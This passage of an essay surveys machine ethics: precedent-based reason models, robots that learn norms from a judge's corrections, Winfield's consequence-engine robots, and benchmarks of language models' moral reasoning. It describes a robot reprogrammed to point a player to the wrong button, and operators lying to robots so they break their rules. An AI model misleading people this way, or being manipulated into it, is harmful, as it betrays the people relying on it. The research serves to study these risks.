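The first two factors favour keeping the promise, and the other two favour permission to break it. In the only decided case so far, someone broke a promise to save a life, and the judge held that this was permissible for that reason. The factors were {*k*₁, *m*₁} and the reason was {*m*₁}, so the decision ranks {*m*₁} above {*k*₁}.

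In the next case, the promisee would also agree, so the factors are {*k*₁, *m*₁, *m*₂}. A judge who forbids breaking the promise can give only *k*₁ as her reason, so her decision would rank {*k*₁} above every set of opposing factors present, including {*m*₁}. That ranking contradicts the precedent, so she must permit breaking the promise.

In another case, the promisee is relying on the promise and hasn't agreed to release the promisor, so the factors are {*k*₁, *k*₂, *m*₁}. The judge can permit breaking the promise because doing so saves a life, which ranks {*m*₁} above {*k*₁, *k*₂}. She can also forbid it because of the promise and the reliance together, since ranking {*k*₁, *k*₂} above {*m*₁} is compatible with the precedent's ranking of {*m*₁} above {*k*₁} alone. But she can't forbid it merely because of the promise.

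If she forbids breaking the promise because of the reliance alone, she ranks {*k*₂} above {*m*₁}. Now suppose someone relies on you although you never promised anything, and you can save a life by letting him down. The factors are {*k*₂, *m*₁}, so the next judge would have to forbid letting him down. If she instead cites the promise and the reliance together, the next judge can decide either way. Two judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons can therefore bind later judges differently, much as Ann and Ben agreed about the violinist but not about the pregnancy.

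These four factors can conflict in nine ways, since each side can have either or both of its factors. The first precedent settles only its own conflict and the one in which the promisee would agree, leaving the other seven open.

### Why the model leaves so much open

The model settles so little partly because it makes weak assumptions about how factors combine. Suppose a second precedent ranks the promisee's agreement above her reliance, {*m*₂} above {*k*₂}. If all four factors are present and each has a fixed weight, the act must be permissible, because *m*₁ outweighs *k*₁ and *m*₂ outweighs *k*₂. In the reason model, a judge can still forbid it by citing *k*₁ and *k*₂ together, because neither precedent ranked that combination. The model therefore allows for the interactions that Kagan thought the additive fallacy overlooks, but settling one new case may take many precedents.

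Horty also describes a simpler model, the result model, which ignores the judge's stated reason and treats all the factors on the winning side as equally decisive. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2025) explain its test as *a fortiori* ("all the more") reasoning. A new decision conflicts with a precedent if it goes the other way even though the new case has at least the same factors in favour of the earlier outcome and no additional ones against it.

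The result model constrains later decisions less than the reason model does. Suppose the promise in the first case had also been trivial, but the judge cited only the saving of a life as her reason. Her decision would settle a later case in which breaking a serious promise saves a life under the reason model, but not under the result model, because the later case lacks the triviality that also favoured permission in the first. A machine that records only factors and verdicts would have to use the weaker result model, so it is worth asking people for their reasons as well.

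Both models assume that someone has already identified the factors and the side each one favours. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, notes that Horty and others who use this approach start theorising only after this sorting. Whether a decision counts as consistent depends on how the sorting is done. In Stevens's example, a cruel parent rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing, and claims to be consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. Likewise, a judge who wants to forbid breaking the promise when the promisee agrees could list "she promised on a Tuesday" as another factor in favour of keeping it, and her decision would then pass the consistency test. The model can show that she relied on the day of the week, but it provides no way to determine that the day is irrelevant.

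The sorting also doesn't allow a factor to change sides. In Dancy's stolen book example, someone would have to notice the theft and leave the borrowing off the list of factors before using the reason model. A holist could accept the model as an account of how reasons compete once we know which way they count, but much of her disagreement with generalists is about the earlier step of deciding which way they count.

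### Building up norms case by case

*Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Canavotto and Horty, 2022) proposes using the reason model to give machines normative knowledge. In the seminar report *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), Ilaria Canavotto describes the approach as a hybrid that builds up norms in a piecemeal, distributed way that is responsive to particular circumstances. She also mentions a possible application to a robot childminder.

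Horty's family example suggests how such a robot might work. Jo and Jack would make decisions as problems came up and tell the robot their reasons, without having to write a complete set of household rules. The robot would add each decision to a shared ranking. If Max asked to stay up with his homework done and only his dinner unfinished, the robot could let him and cite Emma's case. If he asked during a thunderstorm that frightened him, the earlier decisions might not settle the matter, and the robot could recognise this and ask a parent. This ability to tell settled cases from open ones is useful, because a neural network like Guarini's returns a verdict in both.

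Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, explains the appeal of a hybrid between writing norms by hand in a logical language and having a program learn them from data. Each method alone lacks some desirable property, such as transparency or the ability to handle large numbers of norms. The reason model learns from cases while keeping an explicit record of what it has learned. The Viennese science fund WWTF supports a project by Horty, the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

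Real cases would need a richer description than a list of factors, because a factor such as reliance on a promise can be slight or heavy. Horty has extended the model to features that come in degrees, and Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, examines the strengths and weaknesses of that extension.

Another extension adds layers of factors between the basic facts and the final question. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that these intermediate factors have no role in how precedents constrain later decisions, but Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. Intermediate factors might help with Guarini's examples of rape and enslavement. If "violates autonomy" is one such factor, a decision about one act could bear on the other, provided someone has told the machine that both violate autonomy.

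Combining many people's decisions raises a further problem, because the shared ranking depends on who decides first. Suppose Jo thinks a life outweighs a promise someone relies on, and Jack thinks it doesn't. Whoever meets such a case first sets the ranking the other has to follow. Horty claims only that precedent is one sensible way to combine people's values, not that it is the single best way. The claim is plausible for parents who have agreed to respect each other's decisions. It is harder to see why a stranger's early decision should bind everyone who later uses the same machine, especially if they think it was wrong.

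People may also fail to follow the precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a court decides one case for the plaintiff and then another for the defendant, although the second has more factors favoring the plaintiff and fewer favoring the defendant. The first decision may then require a third case to go to the plaintiff, while the second requires it to go to the defendant.

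*When Precedents Clash* (2024) explains that, on Horty's standard account, an inconsistent collection of precedents cannot force any new decision. This would be a serious weakness in a household robot that follows parents' decisions, since one inconsistent decision would free it from all the earlier ones. *When Precedents Clash* avoids this in some cases by discarding a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. This requires a hierarchy, which parents and ethicists usually lack. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* instead generalises the reason model so that past cases no longer have to be consistent.

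### An agent that learns from a judge's corrections

A machine that acts also needs a way to connect its norms with its other goals. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties which actions serve its goal. The simplest way to make a machine of this kind behave morally might be to add a large reward for doing right.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue against relying on rewards alone. They imagine a hospital robot with a low battery. If it resuscitates a patient now, it won't be able to get back to its charger, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Leaving him to recharge may have a higher expected total reward. Increasing the reward for saving a life doesn't remove the problem, because it also increases the reward for the later rescues. They think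 the robot should stay, or at least that people wouldn't trust one that left, and they conclude that robots need explicit constraints. Someone who thinks the robot should save as many lives as possible could deny that it should stay, but would still have to answer the point about trust.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that learns its constraints from corrections. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent enters a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person off.

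The agent's moral knowledge consists of rules and a ranking of them. One rule requires it to wait if someone is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. Before each step, the agent works out which rules apply and whether it can follow them all. If two rules conflict and one ranks higher, it follows that one. A "moral shield" then removes every action that doesn't fit the resulting obligations, and the agent chooses among the remaining actions by its ordinary learned policy.

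Suppose someone is drowning, and the agent can reach him only by crossing the bridge, where someone else is standing. If the agent has not yet ranked the two rules, it picks one at random. If it picks the rule to wait, the shield blocks the step onto the bridge but allows the agent to stay still, move elsewhere on the shore or try to pull someone out.

A moral judge, who may be a person or another program, now tells the agent that it should have rescued the man because he was drowning. If the agent had no rule about rescuing, it would add one. It already has one, so it only ranks rescuing above waiting, and next time it will attempt the rescue.

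This is more informative than a penalty, which would signal that the agent had done something wrong but not why. It also resembles the way people criticise one another. But the agent's ranking is cruder than the reason model's, because it compares single rules rather than sets of factors. Suppose the judge later decides that the agent should wait if a crowd is on the bridge, because pushing them off would endanger many people. If she gives "someone is on the bridge" as the reason, the agent will rank waiting above rescuing as well as below it. She can avoid this only if the agent has a separate label for a crowd. In the reason model, several factors for waiting could together outrank one factor for rescuing.

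The update can also change the agent's ranking of rules more than the judge intended. It ranks the neglected rule above every rule the agent was following at the time, even those that didn't conflict with it. Suppose the agent had a third rule, to radio for help when the railing is broken, and was radioing while it waited. The correction would rank rescuing above radioing too, although the agent could have done both. If the two ever conflicted, the agent would put rescuing first, even though nobody had considered how to rank them.

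Baum and colleagues work through the bridge example by hand, which shows how their design is supposed to work, but they leave testing how well an agent would learn in practice to future work. They also leave open how to deal with inconsistent corrections. For a first implementation, they plan to use an automated judge that applies a consistent set of rules written by programmers. That could test whether the agent recovers the rules, but a harder test would use several people as judges who sometimes disagree.

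Even an agent that learns perfectly depends on its judge. Baum and colleagues distinguish an action supported by the agent's own reasons from one supported by the reasons that actually exist. If a judge taught the agent to put delivering packages before rescuing drowning people, its deliveries would be justified only by its own reasons. The agent also receives labels for the morally relevant facts and a list of first steps for carrying out each obligation, so it doesn't have to recognise that a man in the water is drowning or work out how to reach him.

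### Should like cases be treated alike?

A common reason given for following precedent, whether by a machine or a person, is that like cases should be treated alike. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argues that this principle matters only where the reasons in a case leave the decision partly open. If the reasons in two similar cases fully determine how to decide them, those reasons already justify the similar decisions, and the likeness adds no further justification.

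Marmor writes about courts, but his argument also applies to promises. If saving a life outweighs keeping a promise, you may break the promise today for that reason, whether or not someone else did so yesterday. And if yesterday's judge was wrong to put the life first, the similarity between the cases does not justify repeating her mistake.

A learner can accept this and still need precedents. A worked example can help a student find an error in her method, even though she knows that the mathematics, not the book, makes the answer right. Likewise, a machine that doesn't know how much a promise matters can treat a good judge's decision as evidence. On this view, a precedent's value depends on how reliable the judge was, and the machine should be willing to abandon it if better evidence appears. The reason model has no measure of reliability, since every precedent in the collection constrains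 equally.

When the reasons don't settle a case, its likeness to an earlier case may matter in its own right. Suppose it makes no real difference whether a child stays up to watch a film on Saturday. If Jo lets Emma stay up but refuses Max on a whim, she treats him unfairly. It isn't obvious that this extends to every open moral question. If the reasons don't settle whether I should break a promise someone relies on, it is hard to see whom I wrong by deciding differently from a stranger who faced a similar choice last year.

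Stevens defends comparison on different grounds. She argues that any realistic account of precedent leaves judges some discretion, and that they should use it after considering the best arguments for and against a decision. Comparing the two cases helps a judge see the strongest argument for following the precedent and notice reasons for departing from it. For example, a judge who compares a new broken promise with the old one might notice that this time the promisee had turned down other help because she was relying on the promise.

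Stevens's defence is compatible with Marmor's argument, because reasons can be easy to overlook even if they alone justify a decision. It resembles Dancy's idea that cases remind us of what can matter, though Stevens also wants the comparison to show the reasons for following a particular earlier decision. But an agent that receives its factors as ready-made labels cannot discover an overlooked reason by comparing those labels. The defence therefore gives more support to a program like Truth-Teller, whose comparisons a person reads, than to one that applies the reason model on its own.

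## Robots that simulate the outcomes of their actions

The agent on Baum and colleagues' bridge receives the morally relevant facts as ready-made labels. Some roboticists have built machines that work out a few of these facts for themselves by outcome simulation, which runs a case forward instead of comparing it with earlier ones. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call their simulator a consequence engine. It repeats four steps:

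1. List the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each action to predict what will happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.
3. Score each predicted outcome for danger.
4. Pass the scores to the robot's controller, which selects an action.

In one example, a robot and a human are both near a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
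|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the robot moves ahead right, it bumps into the human at low speed before she reaches the hole. The robot's rule is to pick an action that is safe for itself if the human is equally safe whatever it does, and otherwise to pick the action least dangerous for her. Here, that means moving ahead right. Adding up the two columns would lead to the same choice, but the rule is more extreme, because it would also send the robot into the hole to spare the human a slight bump.

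### Rescuing one robot, or two

Winfield and his colleagues tested the design on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and a second robot, H, stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, which A could detect and H could not. A laptop ran the simulator about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate ten seconds of each of about 30 actions. Simulating further ahead would have left time for fewer actions. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a thesis on how computing resources affect ethical decision-making, analyses such trade-offs.

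On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. Whenever H headed for the hole, A left its route and came close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which turned H away.

The researchers then added a third robot, H2, so that two robots were heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent, so it rescued neither in about 14 runs. In a blog post, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) describes one of these failures as "really great dithering". The engine favoured neither robot, so A tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. A succeeded in other runs because small differences in the robots' starting positions and times made one danger show up first.

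Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a good reason not to let a programmer decide whose life comes first, but a weaker reason to let the robot switch back and forth. The engine starts afresh every half second, so nothing commits A to a rescue it has begun. A robot that picked one at random and stuck to its choice would presumably have saved at least one almost every time, which is better than saving neither on almost any moral view.

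Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two humanoid robots, each about 60 centimetres tall, to implement Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These require a robot to protect humans first, obey them second and preserve itself third. The researchers ran four experiments and plotted five trials of each:

- The robot's original goal was dangerous, and it went to a safe place instead.
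- The stand-in for the human ordered the robot to the dangerous place, and it obeyed.
- The stand-in walked towards danger, and the robot blocked its way, although this brought the robot closer to the danger.
- The stand-in gave an order and then walked towards danger. The robot blocked its way first and carried out the order afterwards.

The robot scores a person's safety by her predicted distance *d* from the danger, in metres:

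*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

If *s* is above 0.75, which happens at about 36 centimetres, the robot considers only its own safety and its orders. Otherwise it considers only the human's safety. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that how the robot combines its predictions into a single value determines which ethical rules it follows.

These experiments show that a robot can forecast and prevent a simple accident in real time. The robot's task is much easier than protecting people, because the researchers programmed both the stand-in and the robot's model of it. The model assumes that the stand-in walks in a straight line and stops when the robot comes within half a metre, which is roughly what the stand-in does.

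Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then used formal methods to check a model of the consequence engine. They verified that it selects actions that keep humans out of harm's way whenever it can. But they note that their system relies on ethical priorities that someone else has already decided, and that it is too simple to handle conflicts such as a household robot's choice between protecting privacy and reporting a problem.

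### Changing one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how much a robot's behaviour depends on the way it scores simulated outcomes. They adapted the shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball, by using two buttons on the floor, one correct and one incorrect. A second robot played the human, who did not know which button was correct. The assistant robot did know, and it could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. It predicted that the player would go wherever it pointed.

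The assistant scored each outcome with the formula above, where *d* was now the distance from the incorrect button. A player who ends up on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up on the correct button scores close to 1. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that turned these scores into a choice:

| Version | What the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
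| Ethical | The player's score | Pointed to the correct button if the player was heading for the wrong one |
| Egoistic | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the player did |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the player was heading for the correct one |

Suppose the player is heading for the correct button. The ethical version of the robot predicts a score of about 1 if it does nothing and 0.08 if it points to the wrong button, so it does nothing. The aggressive version's forecasts are just as accurate, but its scores are −1 and −0.08, so it points to the wrong button.

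Models are useful partly because of this flexibility. Burr and Keeling's *Building machines that learn and think about morality* describes an argument by Lake and colleagues that someone who has learned how the video game Frostbite works can quickly switch to getting the lowest possible score, but that this would be hard for a program that has only learned which moves earn points. Similarly, a robot that can predict what helps people can also predict what harms them.

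Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent the misuse of ethical robots and that laws must do so. Their experiment may overstate how effective the aggressive robot would be in practice, because the player always follows its advice. A person who had lost money twice would probably stop following it, and the robot's forecasts would then be wrong.

### The same forecast with different weights

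A less dramatic change to the scoring can also reverse a choice. Suppose a hospital robot has promised to sit with a frightened patient, and another patient down the corridor is trying to get out of bed. The robot's simulation predicts the following:

- Act A, staying, keeps the promise but carries a 0.3 chance that the other patient falls.
- Act B, leaving, prevents the fall but is certain to break the promise.

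If the simulation predicts a 0.3 probability of a fall when the robot stays, and a fall has a weight of 10, the expected penalty for staying is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The penalty for leaving is the weight of the broken promise. The robot leaves if that weight is 2 and stays if it is 4, even though the predictions are the same in both cases. The simulation supplies the probability, but the weights have to come from another source.

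Better forecasts can still change what the robot does. With the promise weighted at 4, the robot should leave if the chance of a fall is above 0.4. A more accurate simulation might show that the patient is weaker than she looks and raise the estimate to 0.5. The expected harm of staying would then be 5, which is more than the promise's weight, so the robot should leave. A better simulator is therefore useful to someone who is confident about the weights, but it won't settle a dispute about them.

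The rule about the hole gives human safety absolute priority, so it does not require choosing a number. In the hospital case, the robot would have to break its promise if doing so removed even a one-in-a-million chance of a fall. The rule therefore also implies a view about how much promises matter, and that view is not very plausible.

Winfield's engine does not settle any of this. He explains on Robohub, a robotics website, that it inhibits "bad" actions, where "bad" may mean unsafe, unethical or not allowed by an industrial standard. Another Robohub post, *how ethical is your ethical robot*, gives a suitably modest description of the result, saying that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration if consequences matter at all in morality. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the robot can choose the right action all things considered. The post adds that it is harder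 to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties or virtues. In the hospital example, someone who thinks that a promise creates a duty may object to weighing the promise against other outcomes at all.

### When people lie to the machine

A robot with the right weights can still act badly if its information is wrong. Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that solving well-formed moral problems is not enough, because a robot first has to turn what it perceives and hears into such a problem. He imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of drink cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The robot is in a room with a red tower that belongs to someone else.

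The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, and it drives into the cans because it has no rule that this movement would make the tower fall. A programmer could add one, but it might not cover a red tower hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower that topples into the red one. A robot that tried to consider every such possibility might never act. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of identifying an action's relevant consequences without working through all the irrelevant ones.

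Outcome simulation solves part of this problem. A consequence engine that simulated driving straight ahead would predict the collision without a special rule about towers. But its simulator would have to include the towers. Winfield and his colleagues programmed the contents of their arena in advance, so their robot could not respond to changes in the arena.

Simulating the physics doesn't help against lies, however. Briggs tells a story about three improved robots:

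- The first believes everything its operator says. He tells it that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green, and it knocks the tower down.
- The second trusts its own sensors over the operator. He tells it that the owner has given him the red tower, and it knocks the tower down.
- The third stops believing the operator once he gives an unethical order. This defeats the liar, but the robot becomes useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which and can't explain the mistake.

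The second lie is especially hard to detect because the tower looks the same and falls the same way whoever owns it. Briggs suggests that the robot should find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his order would destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. But the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty partly from the operator's own answers, and Briggs doesn't claim to have a solution. His thought experiment shows that a robot with a perfect moral rule can be tricked into breaking it, but provides no evidence about how often such tricks would work.

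### Modelling other minds

To cope with Briggs's operator, a robot needs a model of what the operator believes and intends. Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, give another reason for modelling minds. A machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts such as free will, personhood and moral agency, but philosophers don't agree on how to explain them. Bello and Bringsjord therefore don't expect anyone to build a machine that always does the right thing and can explain itself in terms people understand. They propose starting from the concepts people ordinarily use and the mental processes behind them.

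As a case study, they model people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They add a psychological theory of how people organise concepts to an existing program that simulates mindreading, the ability to infer what others think and want. They suggest that mindreading and the way people organise concepts may together explain much of the variation in people's answers, but describe their results as initial.

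A machine of this kind might explain its decisions better than one built on an unfamiliar ethical theory. But like MoralDM, it would reproduce people's mistakes. And understanding someone's mind is as useful for deceiving her as for helping her, as the aggressive robot showed on a small scale.

### Learning facts and values together

The robots described so far have a simulator that makes predictions and a separate scoring rule that someone wrote. In *Moral Learning* (2017), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that people acquire moral competence differently. He thinks that general learning processes build models of how the world works and of what is good or bad in it, and that these models develop together.

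Some of his evidence comes from animals. When a rat that has explored a maze approaches a junction, activity in its mental map moves ahead along the alternative paths, much as a consequence engine tries out actions. While the rat rests, its map begins to include shortcuts the rat has never taken. In monkeys, neurons track risk and reward separately before the brain combines them to compare options. This resembles the hospital robot's calculation, except that the animal has learned both the chances and the values from experience.

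Railton argues that the need to predict other people leads children beyond their own point of view. Children can predict what someone will do more easily from that person's mental states than from their own. It is also useful for them to notice when an adult plays favourites, even if they benefit, because favourites change. Infants a few months old prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that gets in its way. By eight months, they prefer a puppet that hinders the one that got in the way. Children of three or four resist an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

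These findings are good evidence that children evaluate how people treat one another before anyone could have taught them much about it. They are weaker evidence that general learning explains this, because infants may be born with some of these preferences. Railton notes that the psychologist Kiley Hamlin has suggested an explanation of this kind.

His account also suggests what was missing from Briggs's robots, which could only trust their operator completely or not at all. In a later chapter, *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues that infants have to begin by trusting others, since otherwise they would never get the experience they need to learn whom to trust. They then adjust their trust as people prove reliable or unreliable. A robot that did this could forgive an honest mistake and still become wary of a repeated liar, but it would remain vulnerable to a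 stranger who needed to lie only once.

Railton thinks a machine could simulate other people empathically without sharing their feelings. It would need to model their internal states from their behaviour and give their goals intrinsic weight when it evaluates possible actions. Modelling people's internal states doesn't guarantee giving their goals that weight, since the aggressive robot in the shell game inferred the player's goal from her movements and gave her success a negative weight.

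Railton would reply that this robot is easy to corrupt because its ethics is a separate part. If sensitivity to moral considerations has the same roots as general intelligence, removing it from a highly intelligent machine should damage the machine's other abilities. He points out that psychopaths often have problems with attention and impulse control, and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes even for themselves. But this association doesn't show that a lack of moral sensitivity causes the other problems, or that machines would have them too.

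Railton also grants that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and successful. He argues that they can exploit a community that shares knowledge but are badly suited to building and sustaining one. This is a reason to expect machines that must learn from one another over a long time to do better if they cooperate. It is much less reassuring about a single machine among trusting people, which could profit from their cooperation without contributing.

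## Language models trained and tested on moral cases

A language model can take in a moral case as a person would tell it, whereas Guarini's network needed each case as a string of prepared phrases, and the case-comparing programs needed people to code most of the facts. Because its training text includes a great deal of moral argument, a language model can also give reasons that nobody supplied for that case. Researchers first tested whether the models could reproduce people's verdicts, and more recently many have also tried to test the reasoning.

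### Learning from people's verdicts

The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, pairs descriptions of situations with labels that serve as the right answers. A model does well if it assigns the same labels. One part of the dataset covers commonsense morality, and Delphi's builders used it to help train their model.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi's full training collection, which contains 1.7 million judgements on everyday situations, compared with the 59 cases Guarini used. It also draws on collections about social norms, short moral stories and social biases such as racism. Crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay, made the judgements in all these collections. Jiang and colleagues adopted the judgements unchanged and call them descriptive.

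Adding cases to a collection doesn't necessarily make it more representative. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's method needs a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgement, and they can't see how anyone would determine what a good sample is. There is no register of moral situations to check a sample against, as pollsters can check theirs against the electoral roll. A collection drawn from everyday life may contain thousands of rude remarks but nothing like the violinist case.

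They also object that many of the judgements aren't moral. Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" is "It's bad", and its answer to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" is "you shouldn't". The first looks like medical advice and the second like a religious rule. A defender could reply that ordinary people don't sharply separate these kinds of judgement from moral ones either, and that some philosophers recognise duties to oneself. But a model that learns all these judgements together learns to predict disapproval in general, and a correct prediction doesn't show whether the reason for the disapproval is moral.

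### Agreement with people's answers

Developers soon found that they didn't have to train models specifically on moral verdicts. Zhu and Lazar (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that learning to predict internet text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, was enough to produce at least some moral reasoning. Researchers could then compare general-purpose models with people.

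Correlation alone doesn't show how closely a model's moral judgements agree with people's. If people rate the wrongness of three acts at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a model rates them at 4, 7 and 10, the ratings correlate perfectly even though the model's are two points higher for every act. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Grizzard and colleagues (2025), who found substantial and stable biases in ChatGPT's moral judgements despite their high correlation with people's.

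Models' answers also depend on the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't hold up. Researchers can present the options in both orders and average the results, which removes order bias from the average but leaves it in the model. A model that always picked the first option would save five people half the time and one person the other half, so it would look undecided even though the numbers had no effect on its choices.

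Language models may not show indecision in moral cases where people do. Researchers at Penn State tested leading models on which of several patients should get the only available kidney, and compared the results with people's answers in earlier studies. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that the models gave priority to very different attributes than people did and showed little of their uncertainty. If 52 per cent of people favour the younger of two patients, a model that always picks her agrees with the majority but doesn't show a hospital committee that the choice is close.

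Models also differ from one another. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady tested models released by early 2026 on 100 scenarios. In one, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 per cent of the requests that would have violated a duty, whereas Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Three models scored the responses by majority vote, and all three came from families in the test, so small differences may not mean much. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has written a constitution asking it to hold standards of honesty substantially higher than people's usual ones. Anthropic may therefore have intended some of Claude's departures from common opinion, though a test of agreement with people would count them as errors.

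*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, distinguishes two easily confused problems. The "moral value problem" is whether a model's outputs reflect human values, and the "moral norm problem" is whether it can identify the principles that bear on a case and apply them correctly. Most research has addressed the first. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes a study that called for moral reasoning in models but scored only their classifications.

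### How people rate a model's reasons

One way to evaluate a model's reasons is to ask people what they think of them. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Joshua May, a philosopher who helped write the *Nature* roadmap on moral competence, told UAB that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. He objects to calling this expertise, because that assumes the AI does more than give plausible-sounding advice.

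Readers' ratings of moral justifications can depend on more than the reasons given. In experiments that Google DeepMind summarises in *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and rated their agreement with it. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. They had no overall preference for human justifications and favoured the models' in particularly difficult moral scenarios. But they agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, whether or not a model had written them. Typos, length and words such as "save" also influenced their responses. The ratings therefore measure how persuasive a justification is to readers with certain expectations, and a persuasive justification can still leave out the most important reason.

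Kilov and colleagues set a more structured task in *Discerning What Matters*, asking people and models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, connect these with reasons, combine the reasons into an argument and reach a conclusion. Judges then chose the better of two answers without knowing their source. Lazar says in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the judges rated answers from the models of April 2025 at least as highly as people's. When the researchers added a lot of irrelevant material to each case, the models' results tended to fall relative to people's. Lazar, who worked on the study, now thinks its 12 cases were too few. He also distrusts judges' preferences, because length and style can sway them.

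### Scoring the reasoning against experts' criteria

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to score moral reasoning without assuming that a dilemma has one right answer. In some of the 1,000 cases they collected, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, the model has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the answers.

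Each criterion covers one thing a good answer should include or avoid, with a weight from 1 to 3 for its importance. A model's score is in effect the share of the total weight that its answer satisfies. Suppose the meal case had only three criteria: consider the friend's feelings (weight 3), consider honesty (weight 2) and don't recommend humiliating the friend (weight 3). An answer that overlooked honesty but met the other two would score 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent.

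Chiu and colleagues used half of the cases to test 14 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. They mainly scored the thinking trace, the text a model produces before its final answer. The table gives the percentage of criteria that the traces satisfied.

| Criteria about | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 to 69.1 |
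| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 to 71.0 |
| Integrating considerations logically | 47.9 | 26.9 to 65.1 |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1 | 27.0 to 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 to 85.5 |

(The paper's text gives an average of 41.5 for logical integration, but the models' individual figures average 47.9.)

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how considerations bear on one another. Their scores barely correlated with their results on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Chiu and colleagues also asked the models to reason through 150 cases using particular moral theories. The models averaged about 65 per cent for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but 58 per cent for virtue ethics and 57 per cent for contractarianism, which grounds morality in agreements between self-interested people.

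Models may score low partly because they don't write down all of their reasoning. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models can take steps internally that small ones have to spell out. For models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the available reasoning trace is also usually a summary. If Gemini 2.5 Pro weighed two duties against each other and the summary omitted it, the model would lose marks even though it had done the reasoning.

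Another model, GPT-oss-120b, decided whether each trace met each criterion. Chiu and colleagues checked its decisions against experts' on 7,176 answer-criterion pairs. In its worst category, it scored about 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken matches. This is close to the best score among the models they tried as judges, but the model could still misjudge a fair number of individual answers.

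### Are the models bad at reasoning or the criteria too strict?

Zhu and Lazar think these results make models look worse than they are. An answer to a dilemma usually follows one line of argument, while a list of criteria tries to cover everything that might matter. For a fairer comparison, they had models write criteria, as the philosophers had. The table shows some of their results on 100 cases, using the same judge.

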